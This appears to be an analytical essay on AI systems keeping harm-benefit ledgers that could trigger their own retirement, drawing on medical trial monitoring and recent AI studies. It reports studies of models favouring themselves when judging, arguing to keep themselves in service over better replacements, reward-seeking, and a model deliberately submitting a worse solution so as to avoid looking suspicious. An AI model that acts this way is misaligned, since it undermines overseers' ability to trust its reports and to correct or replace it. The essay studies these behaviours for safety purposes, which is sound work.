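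Blame also depends on which alternatives the account allows. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle within eight seconds, and the manufacturer designed it on the assumption that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer points out that doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the only options are the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob, but the harm was excusable. The manufacturer left a third option, the alert, out of the design. Including it removes the excuse, provided Bob is right that he could have swerved.

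A decision about withdrawal depends on the total effect of ending the service, regardless of who deserves the credit for it. Each party's share of the credit becomes important when someone has to pay, or when the question is whether to replace the model, the operator or the whole service.

### How long to keep counting

A one-year ledger leaves out later effects. Suppose doctors who rely on the assistant gradually lose some of their own skill, and this does $200 million of harm ten years from now. Without discounting, the assistant's balance falls to −$40 million. Discounting reduces the weight of future effects by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, the same harm counts as $149 million today, and the balance is +$11 million. At 7%, the balance is +$58 million. The balance changes sign at a rate of about 2.3%, and rates on either side of that are easy to defend.

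Waiting for the late effects is only a partial solution, because a longer wait makes the list of effects more complete but their causes less certain. By the time a loss of skill shows up in hospital records, the assistant may have gone through several model versions, and hospitals will have changed for many other reasons.

### Prices and limits

The most controversial number in the ledger, the $10 million price of a life, doesn't affect whether the balance is positive. The assistant averts 15 more deaths than it causes, and its other entries add up to +$10 million, so its balance is +$85 million at $5 million a life and +$310 million at $20 million. The balance also stays positive if an hour of saved time is priced at zero. The price of exposed data would have to rise from $500 to $3,700 a person to bring the balance to zero.

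Counting a death caused as worse than a death averted does change the sign. Many people think it is worse, and the doctors' preference for the mild treatment suggests that they do too. Richens and colleagues express this with a number λ, called harm aversion, where offsetting one unit of harm takes 1 + λ units of benefit. If only deaths get the extra weight, the assistant's balance turns negative once a death caused counts for more than 1.64 deaths averted (λ > 0.64). In a study of drug doses based on trial data, they found that allowing for harm in this way led to much less harmful doses without making the drug less effective.

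But giving harm extra weight in a ledger requires knowing both the 40 and the 25, which an ordinary experiment can't measure. If the true numbers were 100 and 85, the balance would already be negative at a weight of 1.19. If they were 15 and 0, no extra weight on deaths could make it negative.

Some people might object to converting harms and benefits into a common unit at all, because exposing someone's medical history wrongs that person and no amount of time saved for others can make up for it. Values that can't be measured in a common unit are called *incommensurable*. A designer could respect this objection by taking privacy out of the sum and giving it its own limit. For example, the service could be required to stop if it exposes the private information of more than 10,000 people, whatever else it achieves. This limit would be arbitrary, as a conversion rate would be, but the public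 could understand and debate it more easily.

Scoring is another way to avoid putting prices on harms and benefits, but scores don't work well as entries in a balance. The tables from SCSP have users rate each kind of harm and benefit from 1 to 5. A system with clear risks of physical harm gets a 5 for physical injury, and one that amplifies existing inequalities gets a 5 for economic loss. Adding these scores would treat the two as equally bad. A 5 also doesn't record how many people were hurt, so 25 deaths and 2,500 deaths could get the same score. The tables are meant for deciding which systems deserve attention, and the scores are fine for that purpose.

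A single total also doesn't show who was harmed. The 40 people the assistant saved are not the 25 who died. Suppose that among fluent English speakers it averted 38 deaths and caused 10, and among everyone else it averted 2 and caused 15. Counting only deaths, its balance is +$280 million for the fluent speakers and −$130 million for the others. The total is the same as before, so it doesn't reveal the net harm to the second group. Permanent retirement would also be the wrong response. The operator should stop offering the assistant to the people it harms, or fix it for them, and keep it for the rest.

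### The Women's Health Initiative

Medical researchers have kept a similar ledger and acted on it. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested, among other things, whether hormone pills prevent disease in healthy women after menopause. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, reported that 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 had received the hormones and 8,102 a placebo. The women were assigned at random, so the placebo group provided a proper baseline.

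To weigh harms against benefits, the researchers used a *global index*. It counted each woman once, at the first of eight events: coronary heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast cancer, cancer of the womb lining, bowel cancer, a broken hip, or death from any other cause. A broken hip therefore counted as much as a death.

An independent board watched the results and could recommend stopping. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, explain how the board got its rules. Statisticians wrote imaginary interim results with different mixtures of benefit and harm, asked each board member whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be undecided, and built the rules from the answers. The board formally approved the rules in early 1998, after one interim analysis, but they had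 been nearly final for a year.

The index alone could not stop the trial. The board would consider stopping for harm only if results for a particular disease crossed a statistical boundary and the index also pointed towards overall harm. Stopping for benefit required stronger evidence, and only a reduction in heart disease could trigger it. The researchers deliberately made it easier to stop for harm than for benefit because the volunteers were healthy and had the most to lose.

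One of the rules gave little weight to early differences, because the designers expected the hormones to act slowly. Differences got full weight only after three years for heart disease and ten for cancer. The rule worked badly because the harm to the heart and blood vessels came early, and the weighted figures were slow to show it. The board asked for unweighted figures as well. On its recommendation, the investigators warned the participants about heart attacks, strokes and clots in 2000 and again in 2001, while the trial went on.

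On May 31, 2002, breast cancer was past its boundary and the index pointed to harm. The board recommended stopping, about three years early. These were the estimated effects:

| Event | Change per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | +7 |
| Stroke | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lung | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | +8 |
| Bowel cancer | −6 |
| Broken hip | −5 |
| Global index | +19 |

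The overall death rate was almost the same in both groups, so a ledger of deaths alone would not have justified stopping the trial. *Review study design to understand results* (2002) pointed out soon afterwards that the index also left out relief from hot flashes and other effects on quality of life. That omission made sense in a trial about preventing disease, but it excludes the main benefit for a woman who takes hormones because she can't sleep.

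The longest argument has been about the participants' age. They were 63 on average, and most were more than a decade past their last period, according to *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy*. The 2002 report found no noteworthy differences by age in the effect on heart disease, but later analyses suggested there might be some. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* reports that among women who started early, the rate of heart disease was 24% lower with the combined pills, though the data are also compatible with no effect. The rate was 41% lower with estrogen alone, which a parallel trial tested in women who had had a hysterectomy.

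Roehm (2015), in *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, calculated that for every 37 women who began estrogen in their fifties, one fewer had an event on the global index over 13 years. So the same index could indicate harm from one treatment and benefit from a related treatment for some of the people taking it. Roehm also warned that subgroup results are too weak a basis for prevention guidelines.

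In February 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, removed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the most prominent warnings on six hormone products. It cited a literature review and evidence that women who start hormone therapy within ten years of menopause die at a lower rate. *From Established Care to Precision Menopause Medicine* describes this as a change in how the regulator communicates risk, and notes that it was not based on new randomised evidence. According to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), the FDA changed the labels of three more products in October but kept the warnings about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere on the label.

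The board was probably right to stop the trial, given its purpose. But it judged one combination of hormones, used to prevent disease in women of the ages studied, and people have argued for 24 years about how widely its verdict applies. If an assistant permanently retired itself based on a similar index, it would prevent that kind of debate.

### Measuring AI's effects today

AI has nothing comparable to that trial's index. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes one of the broadest attempts to measure AI's good and bad behaviour together. The benchmark has 460 tests for good behaviours, such as recommending professional help, and 349 for bad ones, such as encouraging emotional dependence. In each test, an AI model plays a teenager or an adult with a hidden aim and pressures the chatbot over several turns. Another model reads the conversation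 and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Human experts agreed with its verdict in about 80% of the cases they checked.

Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbots showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. The gap was wider on physical health (72.9% and 34.9%), largely because the chatbots offered diagnoses and recommended medicines with no clinician involved. They did worst at supporting people's own learning, often because they did students' thinking for them.

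These percentages can't go into a ledger. The tests put chatbots under deliberate stress, so they don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab also says the tests don't measure the effects on users. Those effects can differ even when the behaviour is the same, since a chatbot that recommends a medicine may help one person and poison another.

The benchmark has also moved from net scores to reporting good and bad behaviours separately, leaving the weighting to the reader. An earlier version from MIT Media Lab, online in May 2026, scored models from −1 to +1 in each area of life, with 0 for no net effect. All 14 models it covered were better at avoiding harm than at doing good, the reverse of the current result. Both the models and the tests changed between versions, so the reversal may reflect which behaviours the researchers listed more than any change in AI.

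Economists can value the benefits more directly by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up a service for a month. If 600,000 users of the health assistant each wanted $20, the assistant would be worth $144 million a year to them. This method captures benefits that users notice, including ones that a ledger-keeper wouldn't think to list. But it also counts falsely reassured users as having benefited, because they think they got good advice. Someone who can't stop checking their symptoms might ask for more money than anyone else. The method also leaves out everyone who doesn't use the service.

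Harm is harder to total. The AI Incident Database, the source of Perez's 1,213 cases, doesn't record how many uses went well or how many harms went unreported, so it gives neither a rate nor a total. The difference between the benefit and harm estimates would not mean much, because the first is based on what users feel and the second on what the press reports.

Estimating deaths from a test result requires several more assumptions. Suppose the invented assistant underrated 52% of clear emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in its simulated test, and that 9,600 people a year consulted it in a real emergency. Suppose also that 5% of those it wrongly reassured stayed at home because of it, and that a tenth of those who stayed at home died but would otherwise have lived. That gives the 25 deaths in the ledger. If 3% stayed at home, there were 15 deaths, and if 9% did, there were 45. The balance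 therefore ranges from +$260 million to −$40 million, and the test does not show where in that range the true figure lies.

### When a rough account is enough

A defender of the ledger could accept all of this and reply that rough numbers are good enough when the harm is very large or very small. If the assistant had caused 200 deaths instead of 25, its balance would be about −$1.6 billion. The balance would stay negative at any plausible price for a life, an hour or a medical record, and it would also stay negative if the death count were wrong by a factor of three. If the assistant had caused only two deaths, its balance would be positive unless each death caused counted for more than 20 deaths averted.

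Comparisons can also be less sensitive to uncertainty than totals. With anywhere from 15 to 45 deaths, the assistant might be doing net good or net harm compared with no service. But it does worse than the nurse phone line across that whole range, though by only $5 million at the favourable end. Someone could therefore choose between the two without knowing whether the assistant's own balance was positive.

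This reply seems right to me, but it supports a different trigger from the one in the simple ledger. Anderson and colleagues describe three possible responses to mixed results: stopping for benefit, stopping for harm, or continuing because the balance isn't clear.

A ledger could likewise give a range instead of a single figure, and justify withdrawal only if the entire range were below zero. The health assistant's range spans zero, so its ledger would justify a review and perhaps a pause, but not permanent retirement.

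Such a trigger would rarely go off, and mostly for systems that any competent outsider would also want to stop. It might still be useful, because outsiders are sometimes slow. The Dutch tax authority used its fraud algorithm for six years, and a crude tally of wrongly accused families would have been damning long before the end. But someone would have had to record those accusations as false, and at the time the authority was treating the cases as fraud.

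## Do AI systems judge themselves fairly?

The Dutch officials were reviewing their own accusations, and the health assistant would similarly be reviewing its own advice whenever it updated its ledger. To record a death from false reassurance, it would have to reread a conversation in which it told someone to rest and conclude that this was bad advice. Researchers have tested language models on tasks like this, and most of the results show that models judge themselves too leniently. The size of the bias depends heavily on the model and on how the question is presented.

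### Rating one's own work

The simplest test keeps the action the same and changes only where it appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as writing code or forwarding emails. Sometimes the action was in the model's own earlier turn, and the next message asked for a rating. At other times the same action was in the user's message in a fresh conversation. Self-attribution bias means rating an action as safer or better when it appears as one's own than when it appears as someone else's.

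One task used patches (code changes) meant to fix real software bugs. The software's own tests showed which patches worked, so the model's ratings could be checked against the results. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and random ratings average 0.5.

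When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it ranked about one in a hundred pairs of working and broken patches in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89, or about eleven wrong pairs in a hundred, when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. A ledger with the same fault would record benefits roughly correctly but miss some harms.

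In another task, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. A few ratings flipped completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Flips in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

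The bias appeared mostly when the model had done the work itself. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the rater's earlier turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. So a developer who tested a self-monitoring system on ready-made examples would probably miss the bias. The tasks were short and simple, though, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for a system looking back over a year of conversations.

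The obvious remedy is to have a fresh copy of the assistant review each conversation, instead of asking the original copy at the end whether its advice was good. That requires few resources and should remove much of this bias.

### What a fresh copy would still get wrong

Models also favour their own answers when they aren't told which answers are theirs. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one.

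All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answer quality can't explain the gap, because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answers. Two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and seldom ranked them first, but still ranked them higher than the other models did. The physicians' review was unfinished, so the self-rankings can only be compared with other models' rankings, which could also be wrong.

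AI models are sometimes right to prefer their own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and studied cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a maths problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still preferred that solution 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

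This could be favouritism, or the model could be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by checking how often a judge also chooses another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one exam, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer over a better one about 65% of the time, and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time. Only the 23-point difference counts as favouritism, and it was one of the larger differences. Across the earlier experiments that the paper repeated, this check removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average.

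An assistant with no bias towards itself can still keep an inaccurate ledger, because it may repeat its original mistake when it reviews its work. Suppose it told a man with chest pain to rest because it failed to recognise a heart attack, and he died. On review, the assistant or a fresh copy of it may well miss the heart attack again and leave the death out of the ledger.

### A decision about its own replacement

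*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on a decision about their own service, which gave them a stake that a model rating a patch doesn't have. In each of 1,000 generated scenarios, a company compares the AI system it uses with a proposed replacement. The replacement always scores better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model faced every scenario twice with identical scores, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement.

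The test measures how often a model contradicts itself when its role changes. It doesn't treat either recommendation as wrong, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a small improvement is worth the trouble of switching. The *Self-Preservation Rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system, but recommends switching when it is the replacement. A model that ignored its role would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 25%.

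These are the scores from one scenario:

| Test | System in use | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (GVC) | 75.71% | 84.37% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 60.67% | 61.61% |
| Reasoning (DROP) | 80.61% | 85.83% |
| Average | 72.33% | 77.27% |

When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was given the role of the system in use, it advised the company to keep that system. Its stated reason was that a replacement might fit less well with the company's safety, audit and regulatory frameworks, which the scenario had never mentioned. The same model recommended switching when it was given the role of the replacement and the same scores. The scenario therefore counts toward the model's Self-Preservation Rate.

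The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first. Thirteen of the 23 models were above 40%. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the figures are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how today's models behave.

Contradictions were most common when the replacement was less than two points better, which was the case in about half the scenarios. In these close cases, models in the incumbent's role often invented drawbacks to switching, such as the work of integrating a new system or the risk of losing proven reliability. They dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the replacement.

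Real companies have switching costs, so an existing system that recommends keeping itself might be cautious rather than biased. To check, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to compare the two systems as an outside evaluator with no role in the story. When the gap between the systems was small, this evaluator often favoured the existing system too, which suggests that some of the contradictions in these cases came from the replacement overselling itself.

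Over all the scenarios, however, the model's verdicts were further from neutral when it was the system in use. The verdicts of gpt-oss-20b matched its neutral verdicts 51% of the time in that role and 81% of the time when it was the replacement.

One variant, closer to an impact ledger, described the system in use as a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than an equally capable replacement. The six models tested this way had Self-Preservation Rates between 31% and 78%, so evidence of harm did not remove the bias. All of these answers were recommendations, and a model that argues for keeping itself would not necessarily obstruct an ordered shutdown.

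### Does a label change the verdict?

If bias comes from knowing whose work is under review, the operator could try removing the names. The evidence on whether this would help looks contradictory. Khullar and colleagues had models rate an insecure patch presented as their own work, as another model's work, or without an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

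Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that labelling work as a model's own or another's changes how the model judges it. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to pick the 20 most useful items for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events and other ingredients. Every model picked from the same sentences, so its choices did not reveal its writing style.

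Chae and colleagues first had language models judge selections without labels. The judges showed no preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for differences in judges' harshness and selectors' ability, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The researchers then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection.

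The two shifts are similar in size relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship weak because putting the patch in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues had 4,800 labelled ratings of closely matched selections, which is enough to detect a small but consistent shift.

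The tasks also differ. Whether a patch is insecure doesn't depend on who wrote it, but no test can settle how original a list of story ingredients is, so a label has more room to influence the score. A self-label can also lower a score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

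When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because the judges didn't know which names were their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that GPT-4o showed no preference for GPT over its rivals when queried through a programming interface that didn't tell it what it was. It strongly preferred GPT when told it was ChatGPT, and preferred Gemini when told it was Gemini. But the newer models in the medical study may know their own names, in which case something else explains the drop.

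Either way, hiding the author's name is a weak safeguard. On the doctors' questions, the bias was clear without names, and most of it remained after names were added.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The studies also seem to disagree about whether more reasoning reduces bias. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, the Self-Preservation Rate of gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at low reasoning effort to 37.9% at high effort. Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% with reasoning off and 41.6% with it on. But when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its own code, they found no consistent change in its bias.

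An experiment on the same Claude model suggests why. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between options, one of which was connected to the model itself. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly between the options.

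Anyone who thinks for a while about whether their employer should replace them will notice that they have an interest in the answer. A request to rate a patch doesn't hint at any such interest, so a model can reason about the patch at length without considering its own position. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. The judges in Chae and colleagues' study used high reasoning effort wherever the model allowed it, and an explicit label still changed their scores. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in their tests, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it, particularly in Qwen models.

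If noticing the conflict of interest is what helps, that is a problem for self-triggered withdrawal. A ledger with a rule for retiring the AI that keeps it makes the conflict about as obvious as it can be. A model that responded as Claude Sonnet 4 did would decline to judge, and someone else would have to do it.

### How much bias it takes to change the result

Suppose the health assistant caused 45 deaths, the upper end of the earlier estimate, so that its true balance is −$40 million. If it overlooks four of them, its balance rises to zero and it stays in service. If it had caused 200 deaths, it would have to overlook 159 to stay in service. A mild bias is therefore very unlikely to hide a disaster, but it can easily change the outcome of a close case. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, the bias was also strongest in close cases.

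Many of the assistant's entries are also ambiguous. Somebody has to decide whether a user stayed at home because of the advice, and whether going to hospital would have saved them. No test settles this the way running the software shows whether a patch works. Lowering the assumed share of wrongly reassured users who stayed at home from 9% to 8% would make the balance positive, and nobody could easily show that the lower figure was wrong. Over a year of entries, random mistakes would partly cancel out, but mistakes that mostly favour the assistant would add up, even if it never intends to deceive anyone.

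People can limit bias in the assistant's self-assessment by fixing the entries, weights and threshold in advance. The assistant then couldn't add a large entry for the disruption its shutdown would cause just as its balance turned negative. They could also present the ledger to the assistant as another service's, or give it to a different company's model, which could read the same conversations. These remedies work by making the judge less like the system being judged. If a different company's model is the judge, the assistant no longer judges itself, although it could still keep the records.

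### The models that did well

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 3.5%, which a defender of self-judgment could cite, is good evidence that the bias isn't inevitable and that a capable model can be nearly free of this particular contradiction. But a model can get a low rate either by weighing the evidence or by giving in to anyone who challenges it.

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done some of both. In 23.7% of scenarios it contradicted itself in the opposite direction, favoring the other system whether Sonnet was the one in use or the proposed replacement. In another test with real models and their published scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. A health assistant with this tendency might retire while it was still saving more people than it harmed.

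A low rate in one version is also weak evidence of a low rate in the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%. If an operator switched the assistant from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the service and the ledger would stay the same, but the model judging them would be far more biased.

A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another. Later Claude models also showed bias. Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own, and Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers about one place higher than other models did.

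Models may also behave better because they recognise the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-lowest Self-Preservation Rate, at 13.8%, and about 43% of its outputs contained phrases such as "conflict of interest" or "self-interest". Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether it was reasoning well about the conflict or had recognised the test. When they suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test in two other models, the rates did not go up, which is some evidence that test recognition was not lowering the rates in those two models.

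Low-bias models weaken the objection that no AI system could judge itself fairly. An operator would still need evidence that its own system does. Someone else would have to independently judge a sample of entries from that system's real conversations, compare the results with the system's own, and repeat the check after every update. In close cases the sample would have to be large, because four missed deaths can be enough to change the verdict.

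## Who gains if the harms are miscounted?

The health assistant could overlook four deaths honestly, by misreading a heart attack a second time, or because leaving them out is to its or someone else's advantage. The two errors look identical in the ledger, but an honest bias stays about the same whether the ledger decides the assistant's future or nobody reads it. Miscounting here means error that somebody or something gains from, so it grows with the stakes and tends to reappear after a correction.

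### What an undercount does to the trigger

Let G be the true value of the benefits and H the true cost of the harms, both in dollars. An accurate ledger with a threshold of zero reaches its trigger once H exceeds G. Now suppose the ledger inflates benefits by a factor b and has a recording rate of d, so that only that share of the harm reaches it. The balance becomes bG − dH, and it falls below zero only when

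H > (b/d) × G

If b is 1.1 and d is 0.6, true harm has to exceed 1.83 times the true benefit before anything happens.

| Recording rate (d) | Benefits accurate (b = 1) | Benefits 10% too high (b = 1.1) | Benefits 50% too high (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.50 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 15 |

Omitting harms from the ledger can distort the trigger much more than inflating benefits can. Somebody would probably notice if 40 averted deaths became 400, but the recorded harm, d, can fall almost to zero without leaving a suspicious entry.

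Suppose the health assistant causes 45 deaths a year but records only 60% of them, with every other entry accurate. Its ledger then shows 27 deaths and a balance of +$140 million, when the true balance is −$40 million. With full recording, the 42nd death would set off the trigger. At 60%, it would take 69 deaths, so the service could cause 68 and keep running with a true balance of −$270 million.

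An operator who knew that only 60% of deaths were recorded could divide the recorded deaths by 0.6 to recover the true count of 45. This corrects for a stable bias but works badly against miscounting, because whoever gains from the low count has a reason to push the recording rate down again.

### How a measure goes bad

Undercounting can spread among AI systems without any motive, such as a salary to protect. Suppose 100 services like the assistant each cause 45 deaths a year, and each decides whether to retire based on its own ledger. The share of deaths they record varies by accident. Services that record more than about 91% of their deaths shut down, and the rest keep running. After a year, every service still running undercounts its deaths, although none did anything in order to survive.

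Operators add to this when they compare versions. Suppose version A causes 25 deaths and records them all, for a balance of +$160 million, while version B causes 45 and records half, for a balance of +$185 million. An operator who keeps the version with the better balance keeps B, even though it does $200 million more harm.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. In its mild form, the problem is statistical. A recorded balance is the true balance plus an error, so the version with the highest recorded balance probably has an error in its favor as well as a good true balance. If true balances and errors vary independently between versions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of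 $50 million, the version that looks best out of ten is expected to have a recorded balance about $109 million above average and a true balance about $54 million above average. Choosing by the ledger would still beat choosing at random.

The measure does much worse when the system's behaviour can change the error. The assistant can lower its count of deaths by giving better advice, but it is much easier to stop asking users afterwards how they are. If an operator puts strong pressure on the system to lower the count, it will tend to take the easier route, and the ledger will show fewer deaths while the advice stays the same.

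### Training a model to please its grader

Much of a modern model's training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a developer used the ledger's balance as the score, training would reward the model as much for recording less harm as for doing less.

It is hard to tell whether a model has learned to follow its grader or its developer's intentions, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader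 preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The difference between the two copies' behaviour measures *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

The documents needed to give opposing preferences from two authorities. In early trials they gave only one authority's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. With two opposed authorities, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short programming tasks.

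Højmark and colleagues then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
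| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Over 14 coding tests on neutral matters of style, the models' lean towards the grader also trended upwards during the run. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

Nobody released those o3 snapshots as products, and the results cover programming, not health advice. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. So this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking, but an operator couldn't assume that a given model is free of it.

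Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos that is closer to bookkeeping. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI hiding harms in its ledger this way would record a dozen deaths instead of none, so a believable number of harms is weak evidence of an honest count.

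### Why such habits spread

On December 3, 2026, researchers from several organisations proposed a way to measure which training pressures make a habit more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition, and presents it as common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

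change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces that answer, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to rise together. A trait can spread without earning any reward itself. In a toy simulation where reward depended only on how good an action was, a trait that happened to accompany good actions became more common, and one that accompanied bad actions became rarer. A trait that no action showed could not spread.

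Suppose that 10% of the assistant's entries about bad outcomes are vague, such as "the user's condition worsened". Vague entries seldom count as deaths, so ledgers that contain them tend to have higher balances, and training reinforces them 20% more strongly than precise ones. After one round of training, 11.8% of the entries are vague. If the advantage stays the same, 81% are vague after 20 rounds. This happens without anyone intending to reward vagueness, and reading the training instructions would not reveal it.

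Reward-seeking may also spread because working out what the grader wants earns reward on nearly every task, while a trick suited to one kind of task earns it only there. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, an operator who built the health assistant on a general-purpose model could bring in reward-seeking without ever training on the ledger.

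### The operator's choices

The operator has a more obvious interest in a low count. Suppose the assistant earns it $30 million a year. The operator could protect that income without falsifying an entry by adopting a careful-sounding rule that counts only deaths a coroner has attributed to the assistant. If three of the 45 deaths met that rule, the ledger's balance would be +$380 million. The operator could likewise count exposed data as a harm only after somebody proves misuse.

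Fixing the categories and weights in advance gives no protection if the operator chooses them. Fines have to be very large to deter a miscount. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it in any year, the expected fine exceeds that year's $30 million profit only when the fine is above $300 million. The managers who chose the rule may also have left by the time the miscount is discovered.

### False harms from outside

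A rival gains when harms are overcounted. *Ledger poisoning* means feeding false harms into a ledger to force a shutdown. If the false entries are worth F, the trigger goes off when dH + F exceeds bG, so a large enough F can retire a system that does no harm. For the assistant in its first year, at +$160 million, 17 invented deaths would be enough to trigger a shutdown, as would slightly more than 320,000 invented reports of exposed data. A language model could write either set cheaply. A single user could also tell the assistant that its advice had killed a relative, and the assistant would have no way to check.

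Because decommissioning is permanent, competitors have more to gain from sending false reports of harm. A report that pauses the assistant for two weeks gives a competitor extra customers for those two weeks, but if the service ends, the competitor could keep them permanently. An extortionist could also demand money for not sending such reports.

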